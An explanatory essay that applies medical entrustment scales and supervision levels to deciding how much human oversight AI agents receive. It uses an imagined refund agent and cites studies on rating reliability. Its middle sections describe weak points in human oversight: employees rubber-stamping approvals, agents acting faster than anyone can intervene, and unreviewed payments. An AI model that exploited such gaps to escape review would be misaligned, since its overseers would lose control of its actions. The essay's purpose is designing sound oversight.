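# Entrustment scales from medical and professional training as a model for promoting AI agents

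## How trainees earn independence, and what promoting an AI agent means

Supervisors use an entrustment scale to record how much supervision someone needs for a particular task. Educators devised these scales for doctors in training. The usual version has five levels, ranging from only watching to supervising others. Pilots, electricians and new employees also gain independence in steps, while someone more experienced observes their work. Companies now face a similar decision about AI agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to take actions such as sending a message or issuing a refund. They must decide how much an agent should do before a person reviews its work.

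### From lists of qualities to pieces of work

The idea behind the scales comes from Olle ten Cate, an education researcher at University Medical Center Utrecht, who proposed it in 2005 to fix problems with an earlier reform. Until late in the twentieth century, doctors became specialists mostly by completing a set number of years of training. *Bringing competencies closer to day-to-day clinical work through entrustable professional activities* (ten Cate, Tobin and Stokes, 2017) describes the specialty training of that period as relatively unstructured, with implicit objectives and inconsistent assessment. According to *A primer on entrustable professional activities* (ten Cate, 2017), professional colleges grew uneasy that a fixed number of years led automatically to a licence. Worries about patient safety added to the pressure for change. So the reformers listed the competencies that a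 good doctor has. A competency is a characteristic of a person, such as a skill, an attitude or a body of knowledge. The Canadian framework, CanMEDS, covers communication, collaboration and professionalism as well as medical expertise, and other countries wrote their own frameworks.

The lists of competencies became long, and then abstract. Educators split the broad domains into sub-competencies, key competencies, core competencies and enabling competencies, and *Competency-Based Postgraduate Medical Education* describes how the results drifted away from practice. One of its examples is "ethical conduct toward patients", which is a condition for doing many tasks properly rather than a task a trainee can finish. Supervisors also had trouble marking trainees on competency scales, and the marks often did not help them judge whom to trust to work alone, as ten Cate (2016) notes in *Entrustment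 as Assessment*. A supervisor who has given a resident (a qualified doctor in specialty training) four out of five for communication and three for collaboration still has to decide whether the resident can work overnight without supervision.

Ten Cate (2006), in *Trust, competence, and the supervisor's role in postgraduate training*, imagined two residents on night shift, one with A grades in the examinations and the other with Bs, each facing a critically ill patient. He warned that competence does not necessarily predict performance, so we cannot tell from their grades which of them will cope.

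His remedy was to start from the work. An entrustable professional activity, or EPA, is a unit of professional work that a supervisor can hand to a trainee who has shown enough competence to do it. Examples include managing patients with cataract and handling a normal delivery. Ten Cate and Taylor, in *The recommended description of an entrustable professional activity*, compare an EPA to a job description and competencies to a description of a person. A person can have competencies but can't have an EPA, because an EPA is work that needs doing.

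An EPA can be as small as a student nurse taking a patient's temperature and entering it in the record. The hospital has entrusted the student with that task if the work, in ten Cate and Taylor's phrase, "does not have to be checked again". A medical student who ranks possible diagnoses for a supervisor to verify every time is doing a good exercise, but has not been entrusted with the task.

The supervisor first asks whether the trainee can do the whole task unsupervised. If not, the competencies help to explain what is missing. Lindeman, Petrusa and Phitayakorn (2017), writing for surgeons, therefore call EPAs a complement to competencies. The idea spread quickly, though practical use has grown more slowly. By May 2020, a search of the medical literature found more than 450 articles with "entrustable" in the title or abstract. In *Entrustable Professional Activities and Entrustment Decision-Making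 in Health Professions Education*, ten Cate, Burch and colleagues (2024) report proposals, pilots or working programmes in every health profession and on every continent.

### One resident and one procedure

A central line is a tube that a doctor threads through a vein near the collarbone into the main vein to the heart. A badly aimed needle can puncture a lung. In his fourth week of surgical training, Atul Gawande had watched the chief resident place two of these lines when she told him to do the next one. In *Complications*, his 2002 book about surgery, Gawande recalls that he forgot to check the patient's platelet count, forgot the towel that goes under the shoulders, and then repeatedly hit the collarbone. The chief resident put on gloves, took the needle and found the vein at once. She then let him do the remaining steps, which he completed with reminders.

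Gawande's second patient bled into her chest wall, and another resident eventually took over. He failed with a third. The fourth weighed more than three hundred pounds and could hardly breathe lying down. Gawande looked to the chief resident to take over, but she signalled to him to keep going, and he got the needle in.

He never worked out what he had done differently, but from then on he could do it. By his seventh year of training he had placed more than a hundred lines and punctured at least one lung. When a patient in intensive care needed a new line, his job was now to stand beside a junior resident and not take over while she missed.

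The chief resident's signal was what ten Cate calls an ad hoc entrustment decision. It covered one trainee and one patient, and it expired when she left the room. A summative decision would give the resident standing permission to place central lines with nobody watching. Gawande trained before EPAs existed, and in his account entrustment depended mostly on the judgement of whoever was at the bedside.

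Surgical educators have since written the steps down. The American Board of Surgery's *Evaluation & Management of a Patient with RLQ Pain and Appendicitis* describes four levels of independence for a resident treating pain in the right lower quadrant of the abdomen and removing an appendix. At level 1, the attending (the senior surgeon in charge) demonstrates and explains. At level 2, the resident can use the instruments but needs active help throughout the operation. At level 3, the help is passive, and in a routine case the attending may only check in. At level 4, the attending comes when the resident asks.

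Most American residents get most of the way up that scale by the middle of their training, though the pace depends on the operation. *The Path to Independence* (Diaconescu, Kasmirski and colleagues, 2026) analysed ratings of 9,966 residents from July 2023 to July 2025. In the third year, 65.3% of residents averaged level 3 or better when operating for appendicitis. The majority reached that level in the second year for soft tissue infections, but only in the fourth for colon disease and inguinal hernia. A third-year resident may so be close to independent in one operation and need active help in another, which a single grade for surgical skill would hide.

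### Being able to and being allowed to

An entrustment decision assesses what a trainee can do, as an examination does, but it also changes what the trainee is allowed to do. Ten Cate and colleagues compare it to a driving licence. A learner who drives well the day before the test still needs someone in the passenger seat, but can drive alone after passing, even though the test didn't improve their driving.

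Trainees are sometimes allowed to do less than they are competent to do, for reasons that have little to do with them. Gawande describes what happens when an attending brings a sick relative in for surgery. People at the hospital think hard about how much the residents should do, and no first-timer will place that patient's central line. The residents are as skilled as before, but the hospital will accept less risk.

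People can also be given permission to do a task before they are competent at it, which is more dangerous. In 1986 the surgeons at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London changed to a new operation for babies born with the two great arteries of the heart transposed. They were fully qualified, and no rule required anyone to supervise them, although they were beginners at this operation. A quarter of the first seventy babies died in surgery, compared with 6% with the older operation. In the next hundred operations, five babies died. The decision to adopt the new operation is easy to defend, because life expectancy was 63 years with it and 47 with the older one. But the surgeons' general licence to operate was a poor guide to who was ready to perform it. Ten Cate and Taylor see a similar gap in robotic surgery, where surgeons who have taken voluntary courses may use the technology at their own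 discretion. Granting permission task by task is meant to close such gaps.

### What a company changes when it promotes an agent

Writers on AI agents make much the same distinction, mostly without drawing on medicine. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent operates without its user's involvement, and treats it as a design decision that need not follow closely from capability. A developer could make one agent stop for approval at every step and let an equally capable one run to the end. *Agentic AI in medicine* (2026) treats autonomy as a property of a particular task, setting and set of permissions, not of the model. This is close to ten Cate's point that nobody possesses an EPA. However, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), most evaluations of agents' autonomy still rely on capability benchmarks, which makes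 it easy to mistake a high score for a reason to stop checking.

*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this distinction with AI systems at ExxonMobil, the researchers' own company. One system finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. Zheng and colleagues judge it capable of pursuing an open-ended goal through many steps, but a person must approve its consequential actions because a badly chosen repair can corrupt data at later stages. Another system helps engineers work through some 20,000 field reports a year. It could carry out tasks under supervision, but the company lets it only advise, because a wrong choice of equipment is hard to undo once the equipment is down a well.

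In this scheme, capability sets a ceiling, and the company picks a level at or below it by considering risk, reversibility and who will answer for mistakes. The company can later raise the level without reassessing the system's capability. The ceiling seems right, but the medical case gives some reason for caution about skipping the reassessment. Competence and permission are different things, but how much competence is enough depends on what is permitted. A resident at level 3 on the appendicitis scale can do a basic operation but will not recognise abnormalities. This is tolerable with an attending within reach. Without one, the same resident is no longer good enough, because noticing abnormalities has become part of the resident's job.

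Promoting an agent means letting it do a given task with less human supervision. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) proposes a design close to the EPA model. The agent has a separate level of autonomy for each skill and cannot promote itself. Each promotion beyond the entry level requires evidence of competence at that skill and a recorded human authorisation.

A resident is the same person from one year to the next, but the agent a company promotes is a combination of a model, the instructions the company has written for it, the tools it can use, and any memory it stores. Each particular combination is an agent version, so changing any part creates a new version, even if the agent's name stays the same. Zheng and colleagues likewise want reviewers to examine the model together with the software around it and the setting in which it runs. A fixed agent is one whose version does not change between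 promotion decisions. An agent that saves notes from each case and consults them later is not fixed, even if its model stays the same.

### The refund agent

Customers of an imaginary online shop ask for refunds because a kettle arrived cracked, a parcel never came, or a coat has a stain that may or may not have been there on delivery. The shop sets up an AI agent that can look up the order, read the refund policy, write to the customer and instruct the payment system.

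At first the agent only drafts replies and suggests a refund or a refusal. An employee edits the draft, sends it and makes any payment. By ten Cate and Taylor's standard, the shop has not entrusted the agent with anything yet, because someone checks all of its work. A bad draft takes the employee a few minutes to fix.

After its first promotion, the agent prepares the payment and the message, and both go out once an employee approves them by pressing a button. The employee now reviews the work instead of writing it, and when tired can approve it without reviewing it carefully.

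After its next promotion, the agent acts alone. It sends the refund and tells the customer before any employee has seen the case, though staff may review some cases afterwards. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes whether a person must approve an action, which depends on how the company has designed the agent's autonomy, from whether anyone can undo it, which depends on the action itself. The shop can decide who approves a refund, but it can't make the money easy to recover from a stranger's account.

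Promotion need not change the agent itself. The shop can give it the same model, instructions, tools and memory at every stage, and change only whether the surrounding software files its output as a draft, holds it for approval, or carries it out. If the shop instead connects the payment tool on the day of the first promotion, it also creates a new version of the agent, and the record of good drafts belongs to the old version.

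The months a resident spends under supervision let supervisors assess the resident and let the resident learn. Gawande's three failed lines showed his supervisors that he was not ready, and also helped him become ready. Three wrong refunds from a fixed agent give the shop some evidence about the agent but do not change it. A company that wants to borrow from the training of doctors, pilots and new employees therefore has to ask what it can learn from those schemes about basing independence on observed competence, and how much of their value is lost when the candidate for promotion does not learn.

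## Dividing work into tasks and setting a supervision level for each

People have to define a task before they can decide how closely to supervise it. "Eye surgery" and "refunds" are both too broad. Medical educators have a template for describing tasks that a company could copy almost unchanged. Their scale of supervision levels is harder to copy because much of it depends on where the supervisor physically is.

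### The eight parts of an EPA description

*The recommended description of an entrustable professional activity* provides a template with eight parts. Saskia Imhof of University Medical Center Utrecht supplied its worked example, "Managing patients with cataract".

A task's title should read like a line in a job description. Ten Cate and Taylor prefer "managing patients" to "manage a patient" because the permission covers every such patient from then on. They also object to titles that contain "or". A trainee with permission to "give or receive a patient handover" may be good at only one of the two.

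The specification and limitations come next. They list what the task includes and which cases fall outside it. The trainee must master everything the task includes, even the items that rarely come up. For example, an EPA for researchers called "Obtaining Research Finances" runs from finding suitable funds to defending the proposal before a grant jury, so someone who writes excellent proposals but does badly in interviews is not ready for it.

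The third part describes what can go wrong. For cataract surgery, hazards beforehand include the patient's medicines or an earlier eye operation. During surgery, the back of the capsule that holds the lens can tear, and afterwards the retina can detach or the inside of the eye can become infected. The list also includes the patient's anxiety and wasted money. Ten Cate and Taylor added this part because assessors tend to think about what a bad mark will do to the trainee and forget the trainee's future patients. They warn that a struggling trainee will be promoted by default if nobody has gathered enough evidence to refuse. Promotion by default seems at least as likely with software a company has already paid for.

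The fourth part names the competencies that matter most for the task, which links the EPA to frameworks such as CanMEDS. The fifth sets out the knowledge, skills, attitudes and experience that a trainee needs first. Experience is often measured by the number of procedures completed, which can be misleading. Ten Cate and Taylor cite a study of doctors learning colonoscopy. The usual rule was 140 supervised procedures before independence, but it took 500 before every trainee succeeded 90% of the time. A minimum count is a reasonable condition for considering a trainee for independence, but it can't replace observing their work.

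The sixth part specifies the evidence needed for the decision. At Utrecht's medical school, most of the smaller EPAs require two recent satisfactory discussions with a clinical teacher and two recent satisfactory observations. "Satisfactory" means the teacher is willing to state that the student is ready for indirect supervision. Ten Cate and Taylor treat such numbers as guidelines because they have seen programmes calculate competence from them and make worse decisions as a result. They want more evidence when the trainee will work unsupervised than when a supervisor will still be present.

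The seventh part gives the supervision level the programme expects at each stage of training, and a trainee who is ahead of schedule can ask for promotion early. The last part sets an expiry period, because people lose skills they don't practise.

### How large a task should be

A medical licence covers more work than any educator can oversee, so ten Cate and Taylor use EPAs to divide that work into units that someone can observe and certify. They give no ideal size for an EPA. Taking a temperature is a tiny one, and "Managing an inpatient medical service" is a very large one. Small EPAs can be part of larger ones, as a neurological consultation is part of the clinical consultation. But each EPA should be a whole task that someone could sensibly do alone. If doctors only ever perform a step as part of something bigger, there is little point in granting standing permission for it.

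By this test, looking up an order is too small a task for the refund agent, and customer service is too large. An employee who has watched the agent handle fifty cases of broken kettles has some idea how it will handle the next one, but very little idea how it would answer a customer whose kettle caught fire.

Each task requires its own mix of knowledge and practice, so permission to do one is weak evidence of readiness for another. In the American surgical ratings, most residents came close to independence a year earlier for appendicitis operations than for inguinal hernia operations.

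Permission may not carry over to the same task in another place. Ten Cate and Taylor describe a resident who is allowed to manage complex deliveries unsupervised in a general hospital, then moves to a referral centre where every patient is highly complex. The task has the same name in both hospitals, but the case mix (the proportions of easy, hard, common and rare cases) is different, so the resident may need direct or indirect supervision again for a while. They still want comparable hospitals to recognise each other's permissions, because otherwise everyone would start from scratch in every new job. Similarly, a shop that begins selling sofas should probably return its refund agent to closer supervision, even though the agent itself hasn't changed.

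### Five levels, and the steps between them

At level 1 of the standard scale, the trainee is allowed to watch. At level 2, the trainee does the task with a supervisor in the room, who steps in without being asked. At level 3, the supervisor is outside the room but can come quickly. At level 4, the trainee works unsupervised, and at level 5, they supervise more junior trainees. In a guide from the Society of Teachers of Family Medicine (STFM) in the US, the supervisor is in the clinic or hospital at level 3, and off-site but available for questions at level 4.

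Medical students spend nearly all their time at the bottom of this scale, where it has few steps, so Chen, van den Broek and ten Cate proposed a finer version in 2015. At level 1, their version separates trainees who may not watch the task from those who may. Level 2 begins with the supervisor and trainee doing the task together, and level 3 has three steps. *Developing an entrustable professional activity for providing health education and consultation*, which describes an EPA for occupational therapists, uses this version.

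*Relationship of Preceptor Ad-hoc Entrustment Decisions to Students' Clinical Skills Performance* describes a form in which one step is indirect supervision, where the student can examine a patient alone but the supervisor double-checks all the findings. The five-level scale combines how far away the supervisor is with how much of the work the supervisor checks, and this step separates the two.

*Bridging the gap* studied first-year doctors in an emergency department and proposed active, indirect active and passive supervision as three steps between levels 2 and 3. The rules there required someone to supervise these doctors at all times, so they might not reach level 4 in their first year, however good they were.

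The same number can mean different things in different versions of the scale. On the standard scale, level 5 means the trainee may supervise others, but on the student form it means only that the trainee may work unsupervised. Reporting that an agent is "at level 4" is therefore of little use unless the company also states what the agent may do.

### Help needed this time, supervision next time

Supervisors use retrospective scales to record how much help a trainee needed, and prospective scales to recommend how much supervision the trainee should have next time.

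Surgeons have two well-known retrospective scales. On the Ottawa Surgical Competency Operating Room Evaluation, or O-SCORE, the supervisor chooses one of five statements, from "I had to do" to "I did not need to be there". The Zwisch scale has four stages: show and tell, active help, passive help and supervision only. The American Board of Surgery's levels for appendicitis follow much the same pattern. *Entrustability Scales* (2016) says that scales like these stay close to the question of whether the resident could complete the task independently, which supervisors should be asking anyway.

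Ten Cate and Taylor suggest that the supervisor should state on a prospective form that the trainee is "ready for supervision at level x". On the occupational therapy form, the teacher imagines supervising the same trainee again in a similar task and situation, and chooses how to assign the work.

Atul Gawande's fourth central line shows how far apart the two kinds of score can be even when both are right. The chief resident stood by, signalled to him to keep going, and let him place it. Nobody formally scored the procedure, but on the O-SCORE it is probably a 4 out of 5, "I needed to be in the room just in case", and on the Zwisch scale it is supervision only, the top stage. If she had then had to recommend a level for his next patient, level 2 out of 5, with a supervisor in the room, would have been sensible, because he had failed three times and could not explain his one success.

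A retrospective score can also understate how much freedom a resident should have next time. A surgeon who takes over because the operating list is running late has to give a low score, even if the resident was doing fine.

Ten Cate and his co-authors prefer prospective ratings, which estimate how much supervision someone should have in future. Schumacher, Kinnear and colleagues (2024), in *Entrustable professional activities*, describe entrustment as a decision about the future, not a report of how much supervision someone provided. Ten Cate, Schwartz and Chen (2020), in *Assessing Trainees and Making Entrustment Decisions*, complain that some so-called entrustment scales are only weakly connected to the decisions they are meant to support. However, a prospective rating is partly a guess. *EPA based assessment*, discussing the difficulties of teachers who switched to such a scale, points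 out that they must estimate a suitable level of supervision as well as describe what they saw. Prospective and retrospective ratings can both be inaccurate, and a company would be wise to collect both.

An agent's software can keep the retrospective record with almost no extra work. If employees sent 97 of the refund agent's last 100 drafts unchanged, the log will show it. But a simple count gives the same weight to a corrected spelling as to an employee catching a £400 payment to the wrong person. The shop also can't use it to predict whether next month's requests will look like last month's, or to work out what would have happened if nobody had edited the other three drafts. Somebody has to judge both and sign their name to the judgement.

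### How much independence specialists end up with

One might expect doctors to reach the top of the scale by the time they finish training. The people who run the training often don't require it. *Minimum Supervision Levels for Graduation and Practice* (2026) reports a survey of the directors of American fellowship programmes in paediatric gastroenterology, which train specialists in children's digestive and liver diseases. Fifty-four of the 70 directors replied. On the scale they used, level 5 means working unsupervised, and level 4 means indirect supervision with discussion of a few complex cases. At level 3 the doctor may need that for some simple cases as well. (The paper's abstract describes level 3 as direct supervision for complex cases, which gives some idea of how slippery these labels are.)

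For the five tasks specific to the specialty, level 4 was the most common minimum for graduation, and most directors did not require level 5. The researchers also asked whether the director would let a fellow who had missed that minimum graduate anyway. If the director said yes, they counted the minimum as one level lower. With this adjustment, the median minimum fell to level 3 for all five tasks.

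The level directors wanted varied with the type of work. About three-quarters wanted at least level 4 for digestive disorders, but only about half did for diseases of the liver, bile ducts and pancreas. The researchers suggest the difference arises because doctors who plan to treat complex liver disease often take an extra year of training. For scholarly work, six directors would graduate a fellow who still needed direct supervision and coaching.

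The directors also gave the lowest level at which a practising specialist could do each task safely and effectively. Level 4 was again the most common answer for the specialty's own tasks, and the adjusted median was again 3. So they thought that practising specialists, like graduates, need someone to discuss hard cases with, and they did not regard graduates as less finished than their senior colleagues.

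In 2017 the researchers collected the directors' opinions about hypothetical doctors rather than records of real ones. They gave the directors no standard training in the scale, so one director's 3 may be another's 4. Even so, the survey gives companies a reason to doubt that full autonomy is the natural end of the process. An agent that handles routine refunds and permanently passes unusual ones to a person would be in roughly the position these directors expect of a qualified specialist.

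### The refund task as an EPA

The imaginary shop could fill in the eight parts like this.

| Part | Refund agent |
|---|---|
| Title | Resolving refund requests |
| Specification and limitations | Read the request and any photographs, find the order, apply the refund policy, choose a full refund, partial refund or refusal, write to the customer and instruct the payment system. Excludes orders above £50, claims that a product hurt someone, and charges the customer has already disputed with a bank |
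| Risks in case of failure | Money goes to someone who was not owed it. An honest customer gets a refusal. The agent treats a dangerous product as an ordinary breakage. The same mistake recurs in hundreds of cases before anyone notices |
| Competencies | Interpreting the policy, weighing photographs against the customer's account, clear writing, recognising an excluded case |
| Knowledge and experience | The current policy and product list; a minimum number of supervised cases of each kind, including doubtful ones |
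| Sources of evidence | Employees' edits to drafts, test cases with known answers, complaints, and reviews by more than one employee |
| Expected level by stage | None; the shop lists the evidence required for each level |
| Expiry | A new agent version, a new refund policy or a marked change in case mix |

Most of this is ordinary good management, similar to what a careful shop might write for a new employee. The main difference from medical training is the expected level by stage. A programme can expect a resident to reach level 3 by a certain year because residents improve with practice. A fixed agent doesn't, so a timetable for it would only track how much time had passed.

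The risks deserve the most effort. One of them, repetition, has no real counterpart in the cataract list. An agent that misreads a clause in the refund policy may repeat the error in every case where the clause applies, whereas a surgeon who misunderstands something about cataracts harms patients one at a time, with colleagues around who may notice.

The supervision levels then become permissions in the software.

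| Level | Trainee doctor | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Watches | Reads real requests and writes its decisions to a file that nobody acts on |
| 2 | Works with a supervisor in the room | Drafts the reply, or prepares reply and payment together; nothing goes out until an employee approves it |
| 3 | Works with a supervisor close by | Replies and pays while an employee is on duty to answer its questions and stop payments |
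| 4 | Works unsupervised | Replies and pays at any hour; staff review a sample later |
| 5 | Supervises junior trainees | Approves refunds that other agents have prepared |

A supervisor can learn more at Level 1 about an agent than about a trainee doctor. A student who silently watches an operation gives the surgeon no idea of what the student would have done. The shop, however, can compare the agent's file with what its employees decided in the same cases, without any customer receiving a wrong decision from the agent. Level 2 also translates well, provided the employee reads what they approve, but problems begin at Level 3.

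### When nobody can arrive in time

A resident at level 3 can begin an operation with the attending down the corridor. If unexpected bleeding starts, the resident or a nurse calls the attending, who often has a few minutes to help. Having the attending nearby is useful because problems in an operating theatre often take a little time to become irreparable, and because other people in the room can see them.

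The shop has called the refund agent's supervision level 3, but in practice it has granted level 4. The agent can send the money in under a second, so an employee at the next desk can't step in unless the agent asks for help first. If the agent has misunderstood the case, it may well not ask, and the money will be in a stranger's account by the time the employee opens the file.

Zheng and colleagues encounter the same difficulty in an engineering scheme that also has five levels of permission. At the middle level, human supervision and the ability to undo an agent's actions limit the harm it can do. Above that level, actions may be irreversible, and the company has to get the design right before the agent runs. A card refund that nobody can recover therefore doesn't fit well in the middle level, however attentive the staff are.

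One fix is to restore the time for review by having the software hold each payment for half an hour after the agent decides, so that an employee can cancel it. The benefit is limited because an employee still has to review the requests. If the agent settles 40 requests an hour and an employee spends 90 seconds on each, reviewing them all takes the full hour, which is as much staff time as level 2 requires. If the employee reviews only 10, the other 30 payments go out unseen, just as at level 4.

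When the employee is absent, a payment that needs approval waits until somebody comes back, but a payment on hold goes out when the time is up. The shop can prevent this by allowing level 3 only while somebody is on shift and returning the agent to level 2 when they leave. Hospitals in effect do the same, since a resident can work at level 3 only if a supervisor is close enough to come.

The shop could instead change the action by giving refunds in store credit, which is much easier to take back than a card payment if the shop can cancel it until the customer spends it. It could write one EPA for refunds in store credit and another for refunds to a card, and promote the agent on store credit well before cards. For an agent, whether anyone can undo the result may matter more than whether the work feels like one job. Doctors might find the split odd, since both kinds of refund involve the same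 policy, customers and skill.

Whoever is on duty also needs a way to see what the agent is doing. *Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work* suggests that clinicians overseeing an agent may need to know what it has already done, what it will do next and under what conditions they should stop it. An attending who walks into an operating theatre can see much of this at a glance, but the shop has to build a screen that shows it.

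### Levels written for AI

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* defines its levels by the user's role rather than the supervisor's location. Feng and colleagues follow one request, for help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States, through five levels. An operator plans the work, and the agent suggests searches or summarises a report. A collaborator shares the work with the agent and can take over any of it. A consultant comments on the agent's plans and drafts but may have no way to edit them directly. An approver is involved only when the agent is stuck or needs a password or consent for a consequential action. An observer can only read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch.

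The refund agent that prepares a payment for an employee to approve is at level 2 on the medical scale, because somebody checks every case before any money is refunded. On Feng and colleagues' scale it is close to level 4, because the agent does all the work and the employee only approves it. The ratings differ because the medical scale reflects how much protection the customer and the shop still have, while Feng and colleagues' scale reflects how little the employee has to do. If a tired employee approves everything, the agent stays close to level 4 on their scale, but the medical rating becomes false because nobody is checking the cases. Feng and colleagues list this rubber-stamping among the open problems of the approver level.

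Another problem for the shop is that the scheme defines the user as whoever makes the initial request. Here that is the customer, who would approve their own refund, so the shop has to put an employee in the user's place to use the scheme.

Feng and colleagues also propose a way to find an agent's level, in which evaluators first run the agent on test tasks with no help. If it falls short of a set success rate, they run the tasks again with a person giving approvals, then with a person giving advice, and so on until it passes. The result is the least help the agent needs to succeed, much like a retrospective rating. Hospitals could not use this method, because trainees treat real patients and have to start under close supervision, but an agent can start alone on invented cases. It would still need a prospective judgement before it handled real cases.

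*Entrustment and EPAs for Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Gin, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2025), which ten Cate co-wrote, proposes an AI-specific entrustment scale for tools that do educational work, such as screening applications to medical school. Educators would weigh a tool's ability, integrity and benevolence, and then decide what role it should have in a given task. The decision also depends on the setting and on who is accountable for using the tool, according to a passage quoted in *AI, Automation Bias, and Social Accountability in Medical Education*. By the same reasoning, an obstetrics resident may need supervision again in a new hospital.

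Two related schemes differ on what a higher number should mean. One of them, *SCALES-AI*, was written for teaching in emergency medicine. It runs from 0 ("not appropriate") to 5 ("full autonomy for low-stakes tasks"), with supervision and audit frequency set to match the level.

*Generative Language Models in Medical Education* (Patil, Karabacak and colleagues, 2026) builds on Gin and colleagues' work and orders its levels by the harm an unsupervised error would do. At level 1 the AI does clerical work such as formatting and summarising. At level 5 it helps a committee judge a student's progress, and the school must provide local validation, audit trails and a way to appeal. Level 0 is for unreviewed decisions about grades or admissions, which the AI may not make. So a tool at level 5 is supervised more heavily than one at level 1, which is the reverse of the scale for doctors.

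The refund shop needs both kinds of number, one for how much damage an unreviewed mistake would do and another for how much review it is prepared to give up. If a cheap kettle arrived cracked, a mistaken refund would do little damage and the shop can give up most of the review. If a kettle caught fire, the claim should go to a person however good the agent's record is. None of these numbers is a reason to move from one level to the next. *The Digital Apprentice* criticizes taxonomies of autonomy in general for describing the levels without saying what evidence would justify a promotion. In medicine, much of that evidence consists of supervisors' ratings.

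## How supervisors rate trainees, and what the ratings predict

After an appendix operation, the attending surgeon opens an app and rates the resident who performed it at one of four levels. American surgeons call this a microassessment, and residents can also enter their own. Every six months, a committee reviews the microassessments. It picks one level for each phase of each task on a spreadsheet from the American Board of Surgery and records how many microassessments were available.

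Supervisors often submit ratings days or weeks after a procedure, when they have to rely on memory. *From Assistance to Autonomy* covers 2,799 ratings of doctors training in paediatric emergency medicine. Supervisors sent in their evaluations a median of 12 days after the trainee logged the procedure, and a quarter of the evaluations took 37 days or more. In one comparison, ratings made on the spot and ratings made afterwards gave different levels in 44% of cases. The on-the-spot ratings explained 37% of the variation in residents' examination scores one year and 46% the next, compared with 21% and 7% for the later ratings.

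Many procedures are never rated. American general surgery programmes began using EPAs nationally in July 2023, and *Experience With EPAs During the Year of Progressive Engagement* (2025) describes the first year. Programmes submitted 134,894 microassessments, but the average resident had about nine, fewer than the 18 tasks the board has defined. One institution submitted a single microassessment and another submitted 1,525. Programmes submitted 10,770 for gallbladder disease and 131 for severe pancreatitis.

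The number of assessments completed depends heavily on whether people have to remember to start them. In a group of 21 institutions, the five whose record systems created the form from the operating schedule and sent reminders produced 82% of the assessments. Where people have to start the form themselves, they also choose which cases to rate, and they probably choose embarrassing cases less often than others.

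### How much of a rating is about the trainee

A resident rated 3 out of 5 may be a 3, or she may be a 4 with a strict supervisor or a 2 with an easy patient. Nobody can tell which from one rating, but with thousands of ratings, statisticians can estimate how much of the variation comes from the residents, the supervisors and the patients.

The largest recent attempt is by Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Dependability of Entrustable Professional Activity Portfolios in Otorhinolaryngology Residency*. They analysed 45,526 ratings of 466 ear, nose and throat residents by 448 supervisors, from all 35 of Taiwan's training programmes in the specialty. *Direct observation of procedural skills (DOPS) assessment in diagnostic gastroscopy* reports similar results from the same kind of analysis of British trainees learning to examine the stomach with a camera.

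| Source of variation in ratings | Taiwan, ear, nose and throat | Britain, gastroscopy |
|---|---|---|
| The trainee | 27% | 31% |
| How strict the rater is with everyone | 11% | 8% |
| How the rater sees this particular trainee | 10% | 18% |
| The case, and whatever nobody can explain | 40% | 43% |
| The type of task, the setting and their combinations | 12% | not separated |

About 30% of the variation in supervisors' ratings reflects differences between trainees. Other studies found a smaller share, with 18% for respiratory nurses in *Development and Clinical Validation of an Entrustable Professional Activities Framework* and 5% for pathology residents in *Teaching and assessing intra-operative consultations in competency-based medical education*.

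The usual remedy is to average many ratings. The dependability of an average, which statisticians call Phi, is the trainee's share of the variance divided by that share plus the remaining error:

Phi = trainee variance / (trainee variance + error variance)

Averaging over more cases reduces the error that comes from cases, but reducing the error that comes from raters requires more raters. In the Taiwanese data, the trainee variance is 0.32 and the total is 1.18, so a single rating has a Phi of 0.27. If one supervisor does all the rating, the two rater components, 0.13 and 0.12, stay the same, so Phi cannot rise above 0.32 / (0.32 + 0.13 + 0.12) = 0.56, however many cases that supervisor watches.

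Researchers often treat a reliability of 0.70 as adequate and 0.80 as good. Chen and colleagues estimate that it takes 20 ratings, spread over five supervisors, five tasks and three settings, to reach 0.76, and 30 ratings from six supervisors to reach 0.80. Even 100 ratings reach only 0.88. In the British analysis, which used a slightly different coefficient, nine observations were enough for 0.70 if three assessors each made three, but trainees with only one or two assessors fell short even after 20 observations from each. Only 12% of the trainees had the necessary mix of assessors and observations.

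It is easier to rank trainees than to say what level they have reached. In the Taiwanese data, ten well-spread ratings have a dependability of 0.77 for ranking and 0.65 for level. The figure for level is lower because a strict supervisor who marks everyone down makes every level too low without changing the order. Entrustment decisions depend on the level, and even with 30 ratings its standard error is 0.28 of a level, so a resident who averages 3.5 could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to about 4. On most scales, level 3 means working with a supervisor nearby and level 4 means working without one nearby.

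The Taiwanese estimate may overstate how reliable the ratings are. The residents were at different stages of a training that lasts four and a half years, so part of the variation between them comes from seniority. The estimate also pools ratings of 11 tasks, so 30 ratings are little evidence of whether a resident is ready for any one task. On the other hand, the data cover almost four years and the main model had no term for time, so it probably treated some residents' improvement as noise, which would lower the estimate.

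Supervisors gave ratings about a third of a level lower in difficult cases, but when Chen and colleagues adjusted for difficulty, the unexplained share of the variation in ratings fell only from 40% to 39%. Because no two supervisors rated the same encounter, we can't tell how much of that 39% comes from day-to-day changes in a resident's performance and how much from day-to-day changes in how a supervisor rates.

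### Where raters go wrong

Supervisors rate trainees generously. The pathology residents averaged 4.72 out of 5 across eight items, yet when the form asked whether the resident was ready to do the procedure safely alone, supervisors answered no for 17 of the 73 procedures. This suggests the readiness question was more informative than the eight scores. In *Trainee anaesthetist self-assessment using an entrustment scale in workplace-based assessment*, supervisors gave trainees an average of 6.8 out of 9, and the trainees gave themselves 6.1.

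This is partly because low marks are unpleasant to give. Schick, Eissner and colleagues (2019), in *Implementing a logbook on entrustable professional activities*, interviewed students and supervisors at four German university hospitals. Students said their supervisors avoided negative feedback and gave praise instead, while the supervisors thought the new scheme had made them freer to criticise. The supervisors admitted that they watched students directly too rarely, and some students said they often decided for themselves when they were ready for a task.

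The pressure to round up grows when a low mark would keep a trainee from finishing. The survey of minimum levels found that many directors of paediatric fellowships would let a fellow graduate below the minimum they had just named. American researchers who want to compare residents often use the ratings from six months before graduation, because the final ones bunch together at the top. But supervisors do not always round up. *Emergency Medicine Milestones Final Ratings Are Often Subpar* (Gorgas, Joldersma and colleagues, 2024) reports that graduating residents often missed the target. Residents in that scheme can graduate without meeting the target, which may be why supervisors felt able to rate them honestly.

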